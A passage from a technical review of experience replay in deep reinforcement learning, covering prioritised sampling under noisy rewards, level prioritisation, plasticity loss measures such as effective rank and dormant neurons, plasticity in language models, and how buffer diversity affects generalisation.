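Prioritised sampling lost its advantage when the agent had to choose its own actions. On the same chain, even with a lookup table, naive priority and the expected-error method did worse than uniform sampling, and the full method only matched uniform sampling. With neural networks, the results of 50 runs overlapped too much to rank the methods.

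Panahi and colleagues also ran each method 100 times on each of four other small control tasks, and no prioritised method consistently beat uniform sampling. In Cliffworld, where the agent loses 100 points for falling off a cliff, some runs with uniform sampling collapsed even late in training, and the expected-error method had fewer collapses. Less noisy priorities still did not beat uniform sampling overall, so the researchers doubt that noise explains why uniform sampling does so well. These tasks are far smaller than Atari games, so the results don't overturn the 2015 Atari scores. The chain problem, however, was chosen to suit prioritised sampling.

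### When the surprise is only noise

The full method can also fail when rewards are noisy enough. Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof (2026), in *Correcting Within-Group Self-Selection Bias in Prioritized Replay*, gave an agent a choice between two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 2, while the risky one gives 100 1% of the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 1. The loss equivalence described earlier implies that a learner with Schaul and colleagues' starting values ($\alpha = 0.6$, $\beta = 0.4$) would value the risky action at about 3.3 and prefer it. The learner would switch to the safe action only when $\beta$, the strength of the correction, reached about 0.7.

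The experiment fits this prediction well. When the correction rose gradually from 0.4 towards 1, the agent ended up choosing the safe action, but its average return over training was 1.59, compared with 1.97 under uniform sampling.

Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof point out that prioritised sampling has two effects. It selects states and actions that deserve more training, and for each of these it favours unusually lucky or unlucky outcomes. Their remedy keeps only the first effect. It uses priority to pick a transition, then trains the learner on a random stored transition with the same state and action. With $\beta$ fixed at 0.4, this raised the average return by 0.95, almost the full difference between the two actions. With $\beta$ fixed at 1, it made practically no difference, so tuning $\beta$ can also solve the problem in this task.

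They also tested the remedy on five simplified Atari games. During training, they lowered each positive reward by 30 points with 2% probability and otherwise raised it by about 0.61, which left the average unchanged. They then scored the agents on the normal games. The exact same screen rarely recurs, so to apply the remedy they grouped similar screens with an image encoder. The table shows average scores over training, from five runs.

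| Game | Uniform | Prioritised | Prioritised, with random outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 22.1 | 6.7 | 22.8 |
| Breakout | 13.7 | 14.7 | 14.6 |
| Freeway | 49.1 | 1.8 | 38.6 |
| Seaquest | 26.7 | 2.1 | 25.1 |
| Space Invaders | 73.9 | 19.6 | 75.6 |

Ordinary prioritised sampling failed badly in four of the five games. The remedy recovered most of the lost performance, but it did not clearly beat uniform sampling in any game and was clearly worse in Freeway. These agents trained on raw rewards with a squared loss, whereas Schaul and colleagues limited rewards and TD errors to between −1 and 1. Their limits remove outliers but also make losing 29 points count the same as losing 1.

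### Priority by uncertainty and reliability

Another approach is to replace the TD error with a better estimate of what the network can still learn. Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, set the priority to

$$p = \frac{1}{2}\log\left(1 + \frac{E}{A}\right),$$

where $E$ estimates the uncertainty that more training could remove and $A$ estimates the noise that would remain. If two transitions both have $E = 1$, but $A$ is 1 for the first and 9 for the second, their priorities are 0.35 and 0.05.

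The agent estimates both quantities with ten output heads, each of which predicts a whole distribution of future reward. $A$ is the spread of their average distribution. $E$ combines the disagreement between the heads with the squared distance from their average prediction to the target. Since that target is a single noisy sample, a noisy transition keeps some priority even after the network has learned the average target. Dividing by $A$ stops this priority from growing with the noise.

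In a test with five actions whose rewards had the same average but different amounts of noise, TD-error priority sampled the noisiest action too often and learned the averages less accurately. In a grid world with random rewards near the start and a large fixed reward at the end, it sampled the noisy squares heavily. It still learned faster than uniform sampling, and the new priority learned even faster.

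On 57 Atari games, with three runs each, the agent that prioritised by uncertainty had a higher median score than an otherwise identical agent that prioritised by TD error. This is good evidence that uncertainty is the better priority signal. The main comparison did not include a ten-headed agent with uniform sampling, so it is less clear how much prioritisation itself contributed.

In *Reliability-Adjusted Prioritized Experience Replay*, Pleiss, Sutter and Schiffer (2026) adjust the priority by a measure of how reliable the TD error is, because a wrong value estimate for the next state can distort the error even without random rewards. They report better results than both uniform and ordinary prioritised replay on several small control tasks and on ten Atari games whose scores closely track the median for all 57. Panahi and colleagues found no such advantage for their own prioritised methods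 on small control tasks. The disagreement may be due to the choice of priority signal or to differences in agents and tuning.

### Prioritising whole levels

A designer can also use priority to choose which level of a game the agent plays next. The buffer then holds level numbers and scores instead of transitions. The agent plays the chosen level again with its current policy, so all of its training data is new.

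In *Prioritized Level Replay*, Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020) tested this on Procgen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels. The agent trained on 200 levels of each game and then played levels it had never seen. The sampler scored each training level by the average size of the agent's value errors on its latest attempt at that level. It mostly favoured high-scoring levels, but one draw in ten favoured levels the agent had not played for a long time.

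Prioritised sampling raised average scores on unseen levels by 28% compared with uniform sampling, with significant gains in 10 of the 16 games. The score rose from 3.7 to 10.9 in BigFish but stayed at 5.5 in Maze. The gains appeared only when the sampler used both the level scores and the time since the last attempt. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) still uses TD errors to score levels.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that value errors are highest on levels at the edge of the agent's ability, because the agent fails predictably on harder ones. In two maze-like environments, the sampler did move to harder levels as training went on, although it had no information about their difficulty.

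*DRED* (Garcin, Doran and colleagues, 2024) offers a second explanation, which concerns what the network's features encode. In its example, an agent in a maze sees only the squares next to it, and a trail of coloured tiles leads to the goal. One training level also has a shortcut. An agent that recognises this level from its first view can take the shortcut and ignore the tiles. If a new level starts with the same view, the agent will probably go the wrong way.

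Garcin and colleagues measured how strongly the features encode the level by training a linear classifier to predict the current level from the last layer that the policy and value predictions share. With 200 levels, random guessing would be right 0.5% of the time. The classifier's accuracy was 49% for agents trained with uniform sampling and 35% for those trained with value-error priority. It fell to 19% with a third sampler, which directly favoured levels that were hard to identify.

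Level information matters because it limits how much worse an agent can do on new levels. If $I$ is the information that the policy's behaviour carries about the level, $|L|$ is the number of training levels and $D$ is the range of possible returns, then

$$\text{gap between training and new levels} \le \sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{|L|}\,I}.$$

For 200 equally likely levels, $I$ is at most $\ln 200 \approx 5.3$, which allows a gap of up to 23% of the range. Halving the information lowers this limit to 16%. Across games and samplers, the information in the features correlated with the measured gap (correlation 0.6). But a small gap does not guarantee a good agent. The third sampler had the smallest gap but the worst scores on new levels, because its agents had learned less overall.

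Prioritising levels with high value errors reduces level information because very accurate value predictions can be a sign of memorising. Suppose two levels look almost the same at the start, but the agent goes on to score 10 in one and 2 in the other. A network that uses only what the levels have in common predicts 6, and is wrong by 4 in both. It can remove the error only by using a detail that identifies the level, such as the background. A sampler that avoids levels with low errors therefore avoids those that the network has started to memorise. *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning* (Garcin, Guo and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, found that features held more level information when value errors were lower.

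Later measurements also link level information to value prediction. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, used separate networks for the policy and value prediction. The policy network's features held 20% less information about the level than a shared network's features did, and the value network's held 35% more.

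Level priority can hurt performance when it skews the mix of levels too far. In 3 of the 16 games, it did no better than uniform sampling on new levels and did worse on the training levels. In one of these games, Miner, agents did well on the mix of levels that the sampler chose but worse on an even mix, and adding more training levels did not fix this.

Prioritising levels and prioritising stored transitions both make a learner depend more on experience it predicts badly, including experience that training could never make predictable. Prioritising levels can discourage memorising, and each replay of a level is a new episode with new outcomes. A stored transition has the same outcome every time it is replayed, so a learner that prioritises transitions can come to treat a rare lucky outcome as typical. It therefore seems safer to prioritise levels than stored transitions.

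## Measurements of representations and plasticity inside the network

Researchers can tell from scores that heavy reuse can damage a learner, but not what has changed in its network. To find out, they have mainly measured how many independent features the network computes, how many of its neurons are still active, and how well it can learn something new.

### What the measures show and what they miss

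The last hidden layer of a value network turns each state into a list of numbers, its features, and the predicted values are weighted sums of these. If two states have nearly the same features, the network has to give them nearly the same values. The effective rank estimates how many independent directions the features use. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, put the features of a batch of states into a matrix $\Phi$ and compute its $d$ singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, which measure how much of the features lies along each direction. The effective rank is the smallest number of directions that make up 99% of the total:

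$$\text{srank}(\Phi) = \min\left\{k : \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sigma_i} \ge 0.99\right\}.$$

With singular values of 80, 15, 4 and 1, the effective rank is 3. Some researchers square the singular values first, which gives 2 for the same features, so ranks from different papers often can't be compared. The rank also doesn't show whether the lost directions were useful. In supervised learning, some decline in rank usually helps, because the network learns to treat similar inputs alike.

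Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, count neurons that have become almost inactive. They divide a neuron's average absolute output by the average for its layer of $H$ neurons:

$$s_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,|h_i(x)|}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}\,|h_k(x)|}.$$

A neuron is dormant if its score is no higher than a threshold $\tau$. Suppose the four neurons in a layer have average outputs of 2, 1.5, 0.48 and 0.02. The layer average is 1, and dividing by it gives the last neuron a score of 0.02. That neuron is dormant if $\tau$ is 0.025 but not if $\tau$ is 0, because then only neurons that never respond are dormant.

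A neuron can become useless without becoming dormant. If it gives the same large output for every input, it has a high score but carries no information about the state. The score is also relative, so it stays the same if all the outputs in a layer shrink by the same factor.

A plasticity probe tests the ability to learn directly. Researchers copy the network, train the copy on a new task for $K$ steps, and then discard it. If the loss on the new task is $L_0$ before this training and $L_K$ after it, the fraction of the loss removed is

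$$P_K = \frac{L_0 - L_K}{L_0}.$$

This fraction can mislead when networks start from different losses. A network whose loss falls from 10 to 4 has a 60% reduction, while one whose loss falls from 2 to 1 has only a 50% reduction but ends up with better predictions. Many studies therefore report the final loss or the area under the loss curve. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024), defines plasticity loss as the trained network's final loss on the new task minus the final loss of a newly initialised network with the same training budget. A positive value means that the earlier training left the network with weights that are a worse starting point than random ones.

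The results of every version of the probe depend on the choice of task. A network that has already learned something relevant may learn the task quickly even if it would learn a less familiar one poorly.

### How reuse affects rank and dormancy

Kumar and colleagues tracked the effective rank of the features learned by DQN on Atari games and by SAC on simulated-robot tasks. When they increased the number of updates per environment step, the rank fell earlier and the scores got worse. They also trained agents offline, from a fixed dataset, which is the most extreme form of reuse. On Atari, the offline networks had 512 features but often ended with an effective rank of only 20 to 100. A dataset four times larger, with much broader coverage, did not prevent the decline.

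To find the cause, they varied the training procedure in small grid worlds and on Atari. The rank still collapsed when they re-initialised the network before each new set of targets, so accumulated damage to the weights was not the cause. It also collapsed when the policy never changed, but not when they replaced the usual targets, which include the network's own predictions, with the total reward the agent went on to receive.

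A simplified version of their analysis shows why targets of this kind can lower the rank. In each round of training, the network fits the reward plus a discounted copy of its previous predictions. Suppose that a fraction $s$ of the predictions along some direction carries over to the next round. After $k$ rounds, the weight on that direction is

$$1 + s + s^2 + \dots + s^{k-1} = \frac{1 - s^k}{1 - s}.$$

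Two directions with $s = 0.9$ and $s = 0.5$ have equal weight after one round. After five rounds the weights are about 4.1 and 1.9, and they approach 10 and 2 with more rounds. The effective rank falls as the stronger directions increasingly dominate. However, an exact calculation of long-run value produces the same imbalance, so the imbalance alone doesn't explain why a lower rank would do harm.

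Better evidence of harm comes from the grid worlds, where Kumar and colleagues could compute the true values. As the rank collapsed, even the best weighted sum of the features became a poor predictor of these values, so the network had lost features it needed.

Sokar and colleagues found a similar pattern in dormant neurons. In DQN, the share of dormant neurons rose steadily during training, even at the default replay ratio of 0.25. At higher ratios, it rose faster and scores dropped. Neurons that went dormant mostly stayed dormant.

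They also tested whether changing data or changing targets made neurons go dormant. When they trained an image classifier, the number of dormant neurons fell while the labels stayed fixed but jumped each time they shuffled the labels. In DQN, the number still rose when the agent learned from a fixed dataset, but it fell when they replaced the targets with fixed random ones. Changing targets seem to be the main cause, which fits the results on rank.

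Clare Lyle and colleagues, in a series of papers up to 2024 that Klein and colleagues summarise, separated several ways in which training can reduce plasticity:

- After the targets change, the network first has to unlearn its old predictions. The updates can push a neuron's inputs in the same direction for every example. If the neuron outputs zero for negative inputs, as most in these networks do, it then either stops responding or responds in a purely linear way. A dormancy count detects only the first outcome.
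- Large targets can do damage even when they never change. The network tends to store their large average in its ordinary weights, which makes a few directions dominate its features.
- Weights tend to grow during training. Large weights can make the loss more sensitive to small changes, push neurons into saturation, and change how far each update effectively moves the network.

Heavy reuse can contribute to all of these because it means more updates per step of experience. The experiments do not show whether an update on reused data does more damage than an update on new data. Sokar and colleagues trained agents for the same number of frames at each replay ratio, so agents with higher ratios made more updates in total. An agent with a low ratio might reach the same state if it trained for long enough.

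### Plasticity loss without a replay buffer

PPO has no long-term buffer, but it still reuses data by making several passes over each fresh batch before discarding it. In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) varied the number of passes, which changes the amount of reuse while keeping the data recent. They trained PPO on six Atari games and on four simulated-robot tasks, each with two types of neuron.

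The effective rank of the policy network eventually fell in five of the six games and in seven of the eight robot set-ups. More passes over the data made it fall sooner. Performance collapsed in three of the games and three of the robot tasks. The researchers also tested the networks' plasticity by training them to imitate the outputs of a randomly initialised network. The final loss on this task rose over the course of reinforcement learning, and it rose sharply around the time the rank collapsed.

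In the worst cases, every neuron in the last hidden layer stopped responding. The policy then chose actions nearly at random, with the same probabilities in every state. Such an agent could appear to be still exploring if exploration was measured by the randomness of its actions.

PPO's clipping, often set at 20% and also used in GRPO, should prevent sudden changes like this. The clip applies to each example separately, so it works best when training on one state hardly affects the others. Moalla and colleagues used a small model to show how clipping fails when the rank of the representations collapses.

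Suppose the representation has only one feature left, with a value of 1 in state X and 2 in state Y, and the policy chooses between two actions with equal probability in both states. The same action did well in both. With a 20% limit on the relative change, clipping should stop that action's probability at 60%. The probability reaches 60% first in state Y, and the updates from Y stop. But the updates from X continue, and because the states share a feature, they also change the policy in Y. When the probability in X reaches 60%, the probability in Y is 69%, a 38% increase from 50%. A poor representation thus allows larger policy changes, which can damage the representation further.

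In the experiments, the changes beyond the clipping limit became extreme around the collapse, but they did not correlate significantly with the representation's rank while the representation was still rich. The networks were small and had no normalisation layers, unlike modern language models, so the result does not show that GRPO fails in this way.

In *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Juliani and Ash (2024) tested whether remedies for plasticity loss from other settings work for PPO. Their agents trained for ten rounds in a gridworld with 100 levels at a time. Between rounds, the researchers shuffled the inputs, replaced the levels with new ones, or added new levels to the old ones. They compared agents that kept their weights with agents that started each round with fresh weights.

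Keeping the weights lowered scores when the researchers shuffled the inputs or replaced the levels. When they added levels, keeping the weights raised scores on the training levels but lowered them on unseen ones. The new levels came from the same random generator as the old ones, so the problem appeared even when the data changed only mildly.

Several known remedies failed:

| Remedy | Shuffled inputs | Replaced levels | Added levels |
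|---|---|---|---|
| Resetting the last layer | failed | failed | failed |
| Plasticity injection (adding a new trainable last layer without changing the output) | failed | failed | failed |
| CReLU (neurons that pass on both positive and negative inputs) | failed | helped | helped |
| Penalising large weights | helped | helped | helped |
| Pulling weights towards their initial values | helped | helped | helped |

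Resetting the last layer had clearly raised the Atari scores of SPR, which uses a replay buffer. Here, replacing all the weights helped but replacing only the last layer did not, so much of the damage was probably in earlier layers. Plasticity injection did worse than using no remedy. Layer normalisation restored performance on the training levels but had inconsistent effects on unseen ones.

These results support the view of Klein and colleagues that high replay ratios amplify plasticity loss but are unlikely to be its main cause. They point out that Double DQN loses plasticity on games such as *Phoenix* and *Space Invaders* at its usual low ratio. They also cite evidence that high ratios change how training fails. For example, SAC's gradients explode at high ratios when it controls a simulated dog. The PPO experiments also support this view, because when Moalla and colleagues trained for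 long enough, the collapse occurred at every number of passes they tried, so extra passes only made it happen sooner.

The difference between causing the collapse and amplifying it can be small in practice. If a run at a low replay ratio would end before the collapse, but the same run at a high ratio collapses halfway through, the extra reuse ruins it. The view that reuse only amplifies the collapse mainly implies that reducing reuse won't protect an agent that keeps learning indefinitely.

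### Which changes cause poor performance

A falling rank and a falling score may both result from something else, such as growing weights. Juliani and Ash found that agents with larger weights and more inactive neurons tended to lose more performance. When they put all their measures into one statistical model, the number of inactive neurons no longer predicted training scores, but it still predicted scores on unseen levels. They caution that such correlations don't establish a cause. Researchers have to change one of the measured properties directly and see whether performance changes too.

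Kumar and colleagues did this for rank by adding a penalty to the loss:

$$\sigma_{\max}^2(\Phi) - \sigma_{\min}^2(\Phi).$$

The penalty shrinks the largest singular value and raises the smallest, so no direction can dominate. It generally raised the rank, but its effect on Atari scores varied. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which appears in the table, is designed for fixed datasets.

| Agent | Data | Median change in score |
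|---|---|---|
| DQN | Fixed dataset | +74.5% |
| CQL | Fixed dataset | +14.1% |
| Rainbow | Collected during training | +20.6% |
| DQN | Collected during training | −11.5% |

With the penalty, DQN improved on all 16 games when it learned from the fixed dataset, which is good evidence that excessive rank loss causes some of the trouble there. DQN's score fell when it collected its own data, so the penalty does not help in every setting, and Kumar and colleagues say that it treats a symptom.

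The PPO experiments also suggest that a drop in rank is not always harmful. When Moalla and colleagues had the policy and value networks share all but their output layers, the highest ranks fell in *Phoenix* and *Name This Game*, but so did the number of collapses. In *Gravitar*, where rewards are rare, the same change made the rank collapse completely and ruined performance. Resetting the running averages of the Adam optimiser raised the rank on Atari but was not enough to prevent collapse. In a large study of offline learning, Klein and colleagues similarly found that the link between rank and performance depended on the learning rate and the type of neuron, and that only a very low rank reliably indicated a poor agent.

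A complete collapse directly explains the failure, because a policy whose features are zero in every state can't choose different actions in different states. When the collapse is only partial, rank seems to be a weak predictor of failure.

The causal evidence for dormant neurons is stronger. Sokar and colleagues first removed them during training, and performance did not change. Dormant neurons therefore don't disrupt the agent's current behavior, and any harm must come from lost capacity to learn more. The researchers then tried to restore that capacity with a method called ReDo, which periodically gives each dormant neuron new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero. The network's output barely changes at that moment, but the neuron can start learning again.

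With ReDo, DQN benefited from the extra updates instead of collapsing when the replay ratio rose from 0.25 to 2. The test covered 17 Atari games with five runs each. ReDo also helped with multi-step targets and with a larger network. Because ReDo barely changes the policy or the data when it is applied, these results are good evidence that inactive neurons cause part of the damage from heavy reuse.

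ReDo worked best with a threshold of 0.1, which also recycles neurons that still contribute a little, so its success does not show that complete inactivity is what matters. In the PPO gridworld, resetting the last layer failed, while five other methods that act on the weights helped to some extent. ReDo was the least effective of those five, and when levels were added it did worse than using no remedy.

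Loss of plasticity can directly limit an agent, even when it has good information to learn from. Sokar and colleagues took a DQN network that had trained at a replay ratio of 1 and had many dormant neurons, and trained it to copy the outputs of a much better agent. This gave the network good targets and removed the need to explore. The network's performance still got worse over time, while a randomly initialised network kept improving on the same task. The experiment doesn't show which of the trained network's defects was responsible, since its weights differed from random ones in many ways besides dormancy.

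Moalla and colleagues penalised changes in the inputs to the policy's neurons from one batch to the next. This lowered the number of inactive neurons, raised the rank, improved the probe results and prevented the collapses in *Phoenix* and *Name This Game*. The result shows that damage to the representation contributes to the collapse, but because the measures improved together, it does not show which part of the damage matters most.

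### Plasticity in language models

The evidence on language models comes mostly from pretraining and fine-tuning, with little from reinforcement learning. The closest case is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the better one more probable relative to the worse one. In *Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeated the heavy priming experiment with DPO. They trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model on one small batch 200 times, then on the rest of the data as usual, and its results in mathematics did not recover.

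Their remedy, LoRR, uses each batch of prompts three times. Each pass has four steps:

1. The model writes five responses to each prompt, and a separate reward model picks the best and the worst.
2. The program mixes these new pairs with pairs from the original data. The original data's share falls from 83% in the first pass to 50% in the third.
3. It moves some of the model's weights halfway back to their initial values.
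4. The model trains on the mixture with DPO and, increasingly, by imitating the preferred responses.

LoRR reuses prompts more than it reuses old responses. Its partial reset pulls the weights back toward a capable pretrained model, so the model has far less to relearn than after the resets used in games.

Liu and colleagues counted dormant neurons during training. They call a neuron dormant if its output varies very little from token to token, so their figures can't be compared with those for DQN.

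| Training step | Llama 3B, DPO | Llama 3B, LoRR | Qwen 3B, DPO | Qwen 3B, LoRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 7% | 15% | 16% |
| 40 | 45% | 7% | 44% | 31% |
| 80 | 54% | 16% | 23% | 15% |
| 120 | 57% | 13% | 36% | 14% |
| 160 | 59% | 9% | 27% | 13% |
| 200 | 59% | 17% | 26% | 13% |

The share under plain DPO rises sharply in Llama but goes up and down in Qwen, although Liu and colleagues describe the increase as monotonic. They also treat the distance of the weights from their starting point as a sign of lost plasticity, but by step 200 Llama's weights had moved almost exactly as far with LoRR (0.909) as without it (0.908).

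Llama averaged 26.1 on six mathematics benchmarks with plain DPO, 27.2 with three rounds of DPO on new responses, and 28.4 with LoRR. Gains of this size may be partly noise, because the paper gives averages of 37.95 and 39.90 in different tables for what appears to be the same Qwen set-up. In a further test on five Qwen3 models, LoRR raised the average score on two benchmarks for three of the models, by as much as 12.5 points for the largest, and lowered it slightly for the other two.

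These counts show that fine-tuning can make many neurons inactive and that LoRR largely prevents it. They don't show that dormant neurons limited the models, because LoRR changes the data, the loss and the weights together, and no one probed the models' plasticity. The counts also don't compare different amounts of reuse.

In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models on eight languages in turn, with five billion tokens of each. The models had 5 million to 314 million parameters, excluding token embeddings. After each cycle, they probed the model by training a copy of it on Vietnamese, which was not among the eight, and measuring the area under the copy's loss curve.

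At first, most models learned Vietnamese faster after each cycle, because knowledge of other languages helped. Eventually every model started to learn it more slowly. The larger the model, the later this happened, and the researchers fitted the relationship

$$T = 1.3 \times 10^{-5}\,P^{0.83},$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters and $T$ the number of five-billion-token blocks before the decline begins. A model ten times larger can therefore train on about 6.7 times as much text before losing plasticity. For a billion parameters, the formula predicts a decline after about 1.8 trillion tokens. Earlier work had found that models of this size became harder to fine-tune after more than two trillion.

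Scale thus delays the loss but doesn't prevent it, at least in the range tested. The effect was small, a percent or two in the larger models. Each model was compared with itself after its first cycle, so it could decline by this standard and still learn Vietnamese much faster than a model with random weights.

Three of the smaller models lost plasticity even when they trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages, so the decline doesn't require changing tasks. This training also doesn't use targets built from the model's own predictions, so the moving targets that explain much of the damage in DQN can't be the only cause of plasticity loss.

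The usual internal measures did not track the loss of plasticity. The 12-million-parameter model had some of the most severe loss, but after the fifth cycle its share of dormant neurons stopped rising while its probe results kept getting worse. In the 106-million-parameter model, the average weight shrank for twelve cycles after plasticity had begun to decline. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that none of their measures fully explains the loss. A model can evidently lose plasticity without a growing number of dormant neurons, though those neurons may still play a role in DQN.

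Rank is even less dependable as a warning sign in language models, because it can rise as a model gets worse. In *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, Wang (2026) fine-tuned a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in several ways, with three runs of each. These included training for 1,000 steps on the same eight examples and training on varied data with a learning rate 15 times too high. The table shows the loss on held-out text and two versions of effective rank, both computed after subtracting the average features. RankMe uses the singular values, and the other version uses their squares, which gives more weight to the strongest directions.

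| Training | Loss on held-out text | RankMe | Rank from squared values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.53 | 813 | 175 |
| Eight repeated examples | 4.43 | 878 | 329 |
| Learning rate too high | 3.15 | lower than normal | 183 |

Repeating the eight examples raised the loss by 75% and nearly doubled one of the ranks. A test that treats only falling rank as a sign of damage would have rated the most damaged model as the healthiest. Wang found that the features had spread over more directions but did not determine why. The contrast with DQN fits the earlier finding that rank did not collapse when the targets contained none of the network's own predictions, since the targets in ordinary fine-tuning don't contain them either.

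The measured rank also depends on how it is calculated. In a follow-up experiment with the learning rate too high, RankMe fell in all three runs when Wang subtracted the average features first, but rose in two of them without that step. In a middle layer of the original, undamaged model, one direction dominated so strongly that the rank calculated from squared values was 1.06 out of 1,024, while RankMe gave about 120. A developer who saw only the 1.06 might think the model had already collapsed.

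Wang then built an alarm that combined five measures and responded to changes in either direction. It detected all the damaged models within 60 steps, but it beat a simple check of the loss on held-out text in only one of nine cases, by ten steps. It also went off for healthy models in all three tests. The direction of the change helped identify the kind of damage, since repeated data raised RankMe first and the other faults lowered it. The study used one small model and no reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a rising rank could indicate excessive reuse or have a harmless cause, and a developer would need to test performance on unseen tasks to tell which.

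## Tests in unseen situations and under noise

A high training score doesn't show whether what an agent has learned will work elsewhere. Robustness can mean three things here, and an agent can have one without the others. If a robot learns to walk with sensors that are unreliable throughout training, it has to learn from noisy data. If it trains on a clear floor and someone later pushes it, it has to cope with a disturbance after training. If it must cross a building with an unfamiliar layout, it has to transfer its skills to a new task. Researchers have studied in some detail how replay choices affect transfer. They have begun to study how these choices affect learning from noisy data, but have hardly studied how they affect coping with disturbances after training.

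### New tasks and the variety of the buffer

Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023), in *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, trained DQN agents in a small grid of four rooms joined by doorways. The agent sees the whole grid and can step forward, turn left or turn right. Each task sets the positions of the doorways and the goal, as well as the agent's starting square and direction. The agents trained on 40 of these tasks, with 100 runs of each version.

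The buffer was large enough to hold all 500,000 transitions from the run, so none were discarded. The researchers varied only how long the agent kept exploring. The share of random moves fell steadily from 100% to 1% over the first 50,000 steps in one version, the whole run in another, and intermediate periods in three more. By the end, random moves made up about 6% of the buffer in the first version and about 50% in the second.

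Training scores barely changed, but agents with more varied buffers did better from starts they had never seen. This was true both of reachable starts, which the agent could have got to during training, and of unreachable ones. Suppose that in one training task the agent starts in the top-left room and the goal is at the bottom right. If a test keeps the doorways and the goal but starts the agent in the bottom-left room, that start is reachable because the agent could have walked there. If the test also moves a doorway, the start is unreachable because the agent cannot change the walls.

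Exploring more improves results on reachable starts because the agent practices in more of the states where a test might begin. Consistent with this, the share of reachable states from which the agent played perfectly rose with exploration. Practice can't directly explain the gains on unreachable starts, because every state there is new to the agent.

Exploration changes what goes into the buffer, so this experiment is only partly about replay. A second experiment changed what the learner draws from the buffer. The usual sampler gives every stored transition the same chance, so if the agent has walked down a corridor 1,000 times and into a corner once, the sampler draws the corridor 1,000 times as often. The alternative sampler gives every distinct state-action pair the same chance, so it draws both equally often. Agents with this sampler learned a little more slowly, and the researchers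 doubled the length of the runs to a million steps.

With the usual sampler, test scores began to fall after 500,000 steps, when exploration ended and routine moves started to dilute the varied data. If the buffer again kept everything, the share of random moves would have halved to about 26% by the end. With the even sampler, test scores kept rising, and the agent did better on every measure except the training score. Both agents explored on the same schedule, so this is good evidence that the sampling rule affects transfer.

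Exact states rarely repeat outside a small grid, so this sampler won't work unmodified on robots or video games. *Diversity-Aware Experience Replay via Statistical Leverage Scores* (Saxena and Scheinker, 2026) instead scores stored data by its distance from the buffer's average, relative to the buffer's spread, and draws part of each batch by that score. When a simulated arm had to push an object around an obstacle, scoring short stretches of its movement raised success in rare situations from 0.49 to 0.69, close to the 0.74 achieved by a sampler with labels for the rare cases. Applying the full correction from prioritised replay cancelled the benefit. The rare situations were already in the data, so this did not test transfer.

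### Whether the features account for the difference

Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer also tested which part of the network accounted for the difference. In trained agents, they froze the image-processing layers and the first layer after them, and replaced all later layers with a single new one. They then trained the new layer on narrow data, mostly from agents that had already solved the training tasks and no longer explored.

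The rebuilt networks quickly regained their training scores. They also regained the test scores of the agents they came from, so networks with frozen layers from a varied buffer still did better on new starts. When the researchers froze only the image-processing layers and retrained the next one, the narrow data was not enough for the networks to recover quickly. The advantage must therefore have been in the frozen features. This is some of the most direct evidence that the data in a buffer changes which features a network learns, although the agents that supplied the features differed in exploration, not sampling.

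Varied experience helps even agents that learn no features. Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on a 5 by 5 grid with a separate table entry for each state and action. Training always started in one corner and testing in another. Agents that explored by making occasional random moves learned the training route but often did badly from the new corner, while agents that favoured rarely tried actions reliably found the best route. The new corner was reachable during training, so the table could contain useful values for it. A table has no useful values for states the agent has never visited, so gains on unreachable tasks must come from how a network generalises.

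### Larger benchmarks

Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu then tested the idea on Procgen, 16 games with randomly generated levels. Their agent, EDE, trains several value predictors and explores actions for which their predictions differ. It also plays many copies of the game with different amounts of exploration, so varied data keeps arriving until the end of training. On the full range of levels, its median score was almost three times that of QR-DQN, the agent it builds on. Removing the different amounts of exploration lowered the score. Some of the gain may come from learning the training levels better, since exploration helps there too.

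EDE doesn't use prioritised replay because *A Study of Off-Policy Learning in Environments with Procedural Content Generation* (Ehrenberg, Kirk and colleagues, 2022) had found it ineffective in this kind of environment. More generally, the paper reported that some popular additions to DQN help on Atari but not on Procgen. An Atari agent is trained and tested on the same game, so Atari scores are a poor guide to which replay settings help with transfer.

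More variety can also make an agent's value predictions less accurate. In *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024) used the four rooms again, with 200 training tasks and 200 unreachable test tasks, and added a small share of random transitions to DQN's buffer. Training scores stayed the same and test scores rose slightly, but value predictions became less accurate across the states of the training tasks.

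A simpler example helps explain the benefit. An agent starts at one of the four ends of a cross and has to reach the centre. Each training task has its own starting point and background colour, so on the best routes the colour always predicts the right move. A network can therefore solve every training task using only the colour. Agents trained with PPO, which uses recent data, solved all the training tasks but failed when the background was new. If the agent also visits the other ends of the cross in each task, the colour no longer predicts the right move.

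The harm comes from the targets. An exploring agent often takes actions its policy would not, so the buffer may contain little data to correct the value estimates in the targets, much as in Hussing and colleagues' small buffers. To fit wrong targets, the network has to use some detail of the input that matches them, which can introduce new false patterns.

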